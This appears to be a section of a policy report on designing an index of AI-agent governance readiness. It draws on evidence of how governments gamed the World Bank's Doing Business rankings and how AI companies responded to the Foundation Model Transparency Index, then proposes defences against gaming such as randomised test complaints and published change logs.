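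Governments have tried to raise their rank in the World Bank's Doing Business index. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) examined 51 news stories from 2016 that cited senior officials from 26 countries. In half of those countries, officials had publicly committed to a target rank. Indonesia's president wanted to move from 109th to 40th, and Russia's wanted to move from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, a review by the World Bank's evaluators, found that Rwanda had written a Doing Business indicator into its national strategy for reducing poverty.

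More than 50 governments had committees that used the Doing Business data to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in other countries. They rose 11 places in the ranking, while the others fell 13. Each reform moved them up about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 for countries without a committee.

Doshi and colleagues interpret the last figure as a sign of strategy, since a committee that knows the formula can pick the reforms that count toward the score. Committees may also have carried out their reforms more thoroughly. Governments that were already keen to reform were probably more likely to set up a committee, so the committees didn't cause the whole difference.

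To test whether publishing the ranks mattered in itself, the researchers compared four measures of how hard it is to start a firm in 134 countries before and after 2006. All four improved faster once the ranking existed, but only two still did after the researchers allowed for improvements already under way. The number of procedures was about 2 percent lower and the cost about 5 percent lower, before any knock-on effect in later years. Neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Every country entered the ranking in the same year, so there was no unranked group for comparison. The researchers call the effects modest.

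In an experiment with clearer results, researchers asked 150 American investment professionals how likely they would be to recommend investing in an unnamed emerging economy. Everyone saw the same growth, inflation, unemployment and income figures, which came from India. One group also read that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank.

| Comparison | Difference on a seven-point scale | Likely to be chance? |
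|---|---|---|
| Rank 30 against rank 130 | 1.13 higher | No |
| No rank against rank 130 | 0.98 higher | No, but see below |
| Rank 30 against no rank | 0.15 higher | Yes |

A bad rank put investors off, but a good one hardly attracted them. The researchers report that the second result was significant at the 1 percent level in all four of their tests. But when they controlled for the investors' jobs, strategies and experience, the difference shrank to 0.59, with a p-value of about 0.10, which does not meet that level. The gap between ranks of 30 and 130 remained significant in every test.

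### Did the reforms change anything for firms?

The experiment gave investors only a few facts and measured what they said about an imaginary choice. Economists have found that countries with better ranks attract more foreign investment, but Doshi and colleagues point out that such studies can't separate the effect of the rank from that of the business conditions behind it. For example, honest courts may attract investors who have never heard of Doing Business.

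The effect on practice is more doubtful. The four measures in the before-and-after comparison came from Doing Business, and Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett showed that its legal times are a poor guide to how long firms wait. Governments could therefore have improved every figure in the comparison without any firm opening sooner. Doshi and colleagues take no position on whether the reforms were good, and compare them to teaching to the test.

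The World Bank's Doing Business ranking rewarded nearly any cut in time or cost, so some of the reforms it measured could do harm. Trade unions and the International Labour Organization complained that it ignored what deregulation did to workers, and the Bank eventually removed the labour components from the index. Environmental critics made a similar complaint about faster building permits. An index of agent governance would repeat the mistake if it gave points for closing cases quickly, since rejecting a case is the quickest way to close it.

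There is good evidence that rankings change what governments do, but only weak evidence that they change it for the better. The consultants should assume that governments will respond to whatever the index measures, and should measure things that would be worth having even if governments pursued them only to raise their scores.

### From Chile to the end of the report

In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Bank had manipulated the ranking to undermine Chile's socialist government. He later retracted the claim. Sandefur and Wadhwa wrote in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings* that his theories "probably aren't credible, but neither are the Doing Business numbers". The Bank had often changed its method, and when a new method moves a country's rank, outsiders have trouble telling an honest change from a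 political one.

The next accusation, which held up, came in June 2020, when someone inside the Bank reported irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. According to the World Bank, management paused the next report and ordered audits. The Bank also commissioned an outside review of the method. It disclosed the irregularities in August in its *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020).

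The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale in January 2021 to find out how the changes had come about. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) examined improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition, and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. The Bank's corrections moved China from 78th to 85th and Azerbaijan from 34th to 28th, so the improper changes had not always helped the country concerned.

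Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that investigators reviewed some 80,000 documents and found that the office of the Bank's president, Jim Kim, had pressed for a change of method that would raise China's score, "presumably at the direction of" Kim himself. Kristalina Georgieva, whose role in the 2018 edition the investigators also criticised, said she disagreed fundamentally with their findings. The Bank's board released the investigation on September 16, 2021, according to the World Bank's *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business* (2021), and the Bank ended Doing Business the same day.

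In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer says these events proved him right to worry about how easily people could manipulate the ranks. He isn't neutral, since he had been responsible for the 2017 edition, but the investigation supports him on this point.

The damage could also spread to other indices. The World Bank's evaluators note that Doing Business data fed into the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index and the economic freedom indices of the Heritage Foundation and the Fraser Institute. An index of agent governance that borrows indicators from other publishers is likewise exposed to any pressure on those publishers.

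The report's successor, B-READY, has no overall ranking, so presidents can no longer promise to improve their country's place in it. Governments can still compete on its separate scores, but a better score for something like the quality of an insolvency register makes a less appealing headline.

### What AI companies disclosed once researchers scored them

Governments have started to treat AI indices, which are newer, in the same way. Turkey's national AI strategy for 2021 to 2025 aimed to rank the country in the top 20 on international AI indices. The best record of responses to being scored on AI, however, is about companies. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored developers of large models on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, with the stated aim of getting them to disclose more. The index has now appeared three times.

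| Edition | Who compiled the evidence | Companies | Questions | Mean score | Mean for six companies in all editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Researchers searched public sources | 10 | 100 | 37 | 36 |
| May 2024 | Companies filed reports | 14 | The same 100 | 58 | 54 |
| December 2025 | Seven companies filed reports, researchers compiled six | 13 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 41 | 43 |

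The rise in scores in 2024 was partly a success for scoring. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions. Several revealed for the first time how much computation they had used to train their models, or explained how they enforce their usage policies.

But the companies had also gained the chance to write their own reports. If low scores in 2023 had pushed companies to be more open, the eight scored that year should have done better than the six newcomers. Both groups averaged about 58. The newcomers had also seen the questions and the first results, so scoring may still have had an effect, but the averages suggest that filing a report mattered more than having had a bad score.

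*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes the effect of filing easier to see because the researchers compiled the evidence themselves for companies that did not file. The seven companies that filed averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25. Some of this is a real difference in openness. On six questions that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as a change log, the filers averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. This gap is much smaller, so most of the overall difference probably comes from information that only the company could supply.

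Companies could then respond to their initial scores. On average, they clarified or corrected their answers on 18.9 questions, and their scores rose by nearly 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. Differences between companies' scores therefore partly reflect how many hours their staff spent on the index.

Some points were easy to earn in the first two editions. A company could get one by describing its language model as capable of "text generation". Wan and colleagues now ask which capabilities the developer specifically trained for. However, another new rule can give a company the point for saying that it doesn't have the information and naming the party that does. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 100 percent on usage data, although no company published detailed figures on how much people use its main model. Knowing who holds the figures is useful, but a reader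 who sees 100 percent will assume that Writer published them.

Companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data, its training computation and its energy use in 2024, but none of these in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplies its computing. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it released no technical report for Llama 4. These reversals suggest that scoring had not permanently changed the companies' habits, since repeating the previous year's answers should have been easy.

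Wan and colleagues describe the 2025 average as a return to 2023 levels. The six companies in every edition still score 7 points higher as a group than when they started, mainly because of AI21 Labs and Amazon. Better questions have made easy points harder to earn, but only nine questions are unchanged, so neither figure can show whether the industry has become more or less open.

Bommasani and colleagues describe an older, more encouraging case. In 2017, researchers tested three companies' face recognition systems and found much higher error rates for some demographic groups. A year later, all three had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two systems left out of the first test still had large ones. Because the researchers measured the systems' performance rather than what the companies wrote about it, the companies had less room for relabelling. They could still have tuned their systems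 to the researchers' photographs.

### Who publishes the index, and what else do they sell?

The World Bank had a conflict of interest whether or not any individual exploited it, because it ranked governments, lent to them and advised them on how to raise their rankings. In February 2008, Albania asked the Bank's Doing Business Reform Unit to review a draft law on protecting investors, and enacted the law a month later. In one year the Doing Business team received over 160 queries from countries. When the data for China changed, the Bank was also asking its member governments, including China, for more capital.

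Publishers of AI indices have similar conflicts of interest. Salesforce and ProofAgent.ai publish indices that encourage organisations to get ready, and they sell products to those organisations. Oxford Insights is a consultancy, so the governments it ranks could become clients. A Beijing institute leads the work on the AGILE Index, in which China came first. That doesn't prove bias, because the index counts AI development, where China is strong. But the result would be more credible if someone outside China had checked the coding.

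Academics have conflicts of interest too, and Wan and colleagues disclose theirs in unusual detail. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI. Rishi Bommasani helped write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the 2025 edition compares companies that signed the code with those that didn't. None of this shows that a score is wrong, but readers can use these disclosures to decide which comparisons to check first.

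The ministry's consultants have the same conflict of interest as the World Bank, because their client is one of the 40 countries they score and wants a result above 61. A scoring team that never deals with the client would help. So would a contract that fixes the fee before any scores exist and bars the firm from selling advice to the governments it scores. But the consultancy would then lose advisory work, which pays for many free indices, and governments would lose an adviser who knows the evidence well. A foundation could fund the index instead, but foundations also have favourite causes and may lose interest after two editions.

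### Defences and what they cost

Publishing the data and code lets outsiders find mistakes, as ProofAgent's published scores did. It also lets governments calculate how many points each action would earn. For example, an official can use the Global Index on Responsible AI's formula to work out that three workshops earn more points than naming a body to enforce a law.

Publishing the final figures wouldn't have been enough to expose the changes to China's data either. That edition came out in October 2017, and nobody reported the problem until June 2020. The consultants should publish the original answers and a log of every later change, with the reason and the person who approved it. Experts in some countries would be in danger if their governments could identify them, so the log would need to use code names, with an outside auditor holding the key.

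**Indicators that are hard to fake** narrow the gap between scores and actual readiness. If an index gives a point for having a register of agents, a government can earn it by relabelling an existing list. The consultants could instead pick ten agents at random from those they know to be in use in the country and look them up in the register. If the register lists only half of the agents in use, the chance of finding all ten is about one in a thousand. However, someone has to find the ten agents in each country, which is manageable for 40 countries but not for 190.

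**Unannounced tests** are even harder to fake, because the only reliable way for an authority to prepare for a complaint that might be a test is to handle all complaints well. But such tests become less effective as officials learn to recognise them. Ten polite complaints with complete receipts in one week will look suspicious, so the consultants would have to vary the senders, faults and dates.

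**Rotating the items** stops governments from preparing only for the ones they expect. If the consultants wrote 40 test complaints and sent the same ten every year, an authority that prepared only for those ten would score 100. If they drew ten at random from the 40 each year, that authority would average 25.

Drawing ten complaints at random makes scores depend partly on luck. An authority that can handle 20 of the 40 complaints would score 50 on average, but in about one draw in four it would score 30 or less, or 70 or more. Its score could jump by 20 points from one year to the next with no change in how it works. Keeping four of the ten complaints the same each year would let the consultants compare results from year to year, but governments could learn those four.

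A right of reply catches errors, but the 2025 transparency scores show how much it can reward effort. A rich government can assign five officials to the reply, while a poor one may miss the deadline. The consultants should accept only evidence that existed before the cutoff date, and publish each request with their answer. They should also publish the scores from before and after the replies so readers can see who gained. Some officials will complain less frankly if newspapers can read their complaints, which would discourage threats but also weaken valid objections.

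**Fixed rules for revisions** matter most when powerful people ask for changes. The consultants should settle the method before they collect any evidence and let changes take effect only in the next edition. If a president's office then asks for a change that would help one country, staff can answer that the rules don't allow it this year. The drawback is that if staff discover a flaw in the formula too late, they will have to keep using it for a year. Staff should still correct factual errors at once, as Oxford Insights did when it replaced its wrong ranks, and publish a note on who asked for the correction.

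### How much should governments know in advance?

These defences conflict. Outsiders can check an index only if they can see how it works, but that also lets governments exploit it. Manheim lists secrecy, randomisation and choosing the measure after the fact as ways to hinder gaming, but warns that secrecy undermines trust and people's sense that the measure is fair. A finance minister whose country fell in the ranking because of a secret formula would have good reason to object, and nobody could prove that the consultants hadn't chosen the formula to produce that result.

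The index's designers should publish everything that tells a government what it ought to do, including the definition of readiness, the eight functions, the scoring rules and the minimum requirements, well before the evidence cutoff. Governments can't fairly lose points for failing to meet a standard that nobody showed them, and a public standard lets ministers who want to improve start work. Some governments will use the published rules to find points they can earn without becoming better prepared. The designers should remove those points rather than hide the rules, because a secret formula would eventually leak.

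Secrecy makes sense for the tests. The consultants could publish all 40 test complaints without revealing which ten they will send, when, or in whose name. After the tests, they should publish the ten they chose, the correspondence and the marks, but not the senders' names.

The consultants also need to show that they didn't pick the ten tests afterwards to help or hurt anyone. Before the first complaint goes out, they could deposit the list with an auditor or publish a cryptographic hash of it, which is a short code computed from a file. If they add a long random string to the file first, the hash reveals nothing useful about the list, but it would no longer match if they changed a single word. When the consultants release the file, anyone could check it against the hash. This would also make it harder for a director to drop an embarrassing test under pressure. Someone still has to know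 the list, though, and any of those people could warn a friend in a ministry.

An authority that wanted to game such tests would have to prepare for all 40 complaints. That preparation would be real reform if the complaints cover the ways agents actually harm people in that country, including the shop owner's false tax return. Otherwise, the authority will get better at handling those 40 complaints but may still fail to get the shop owner a refund.
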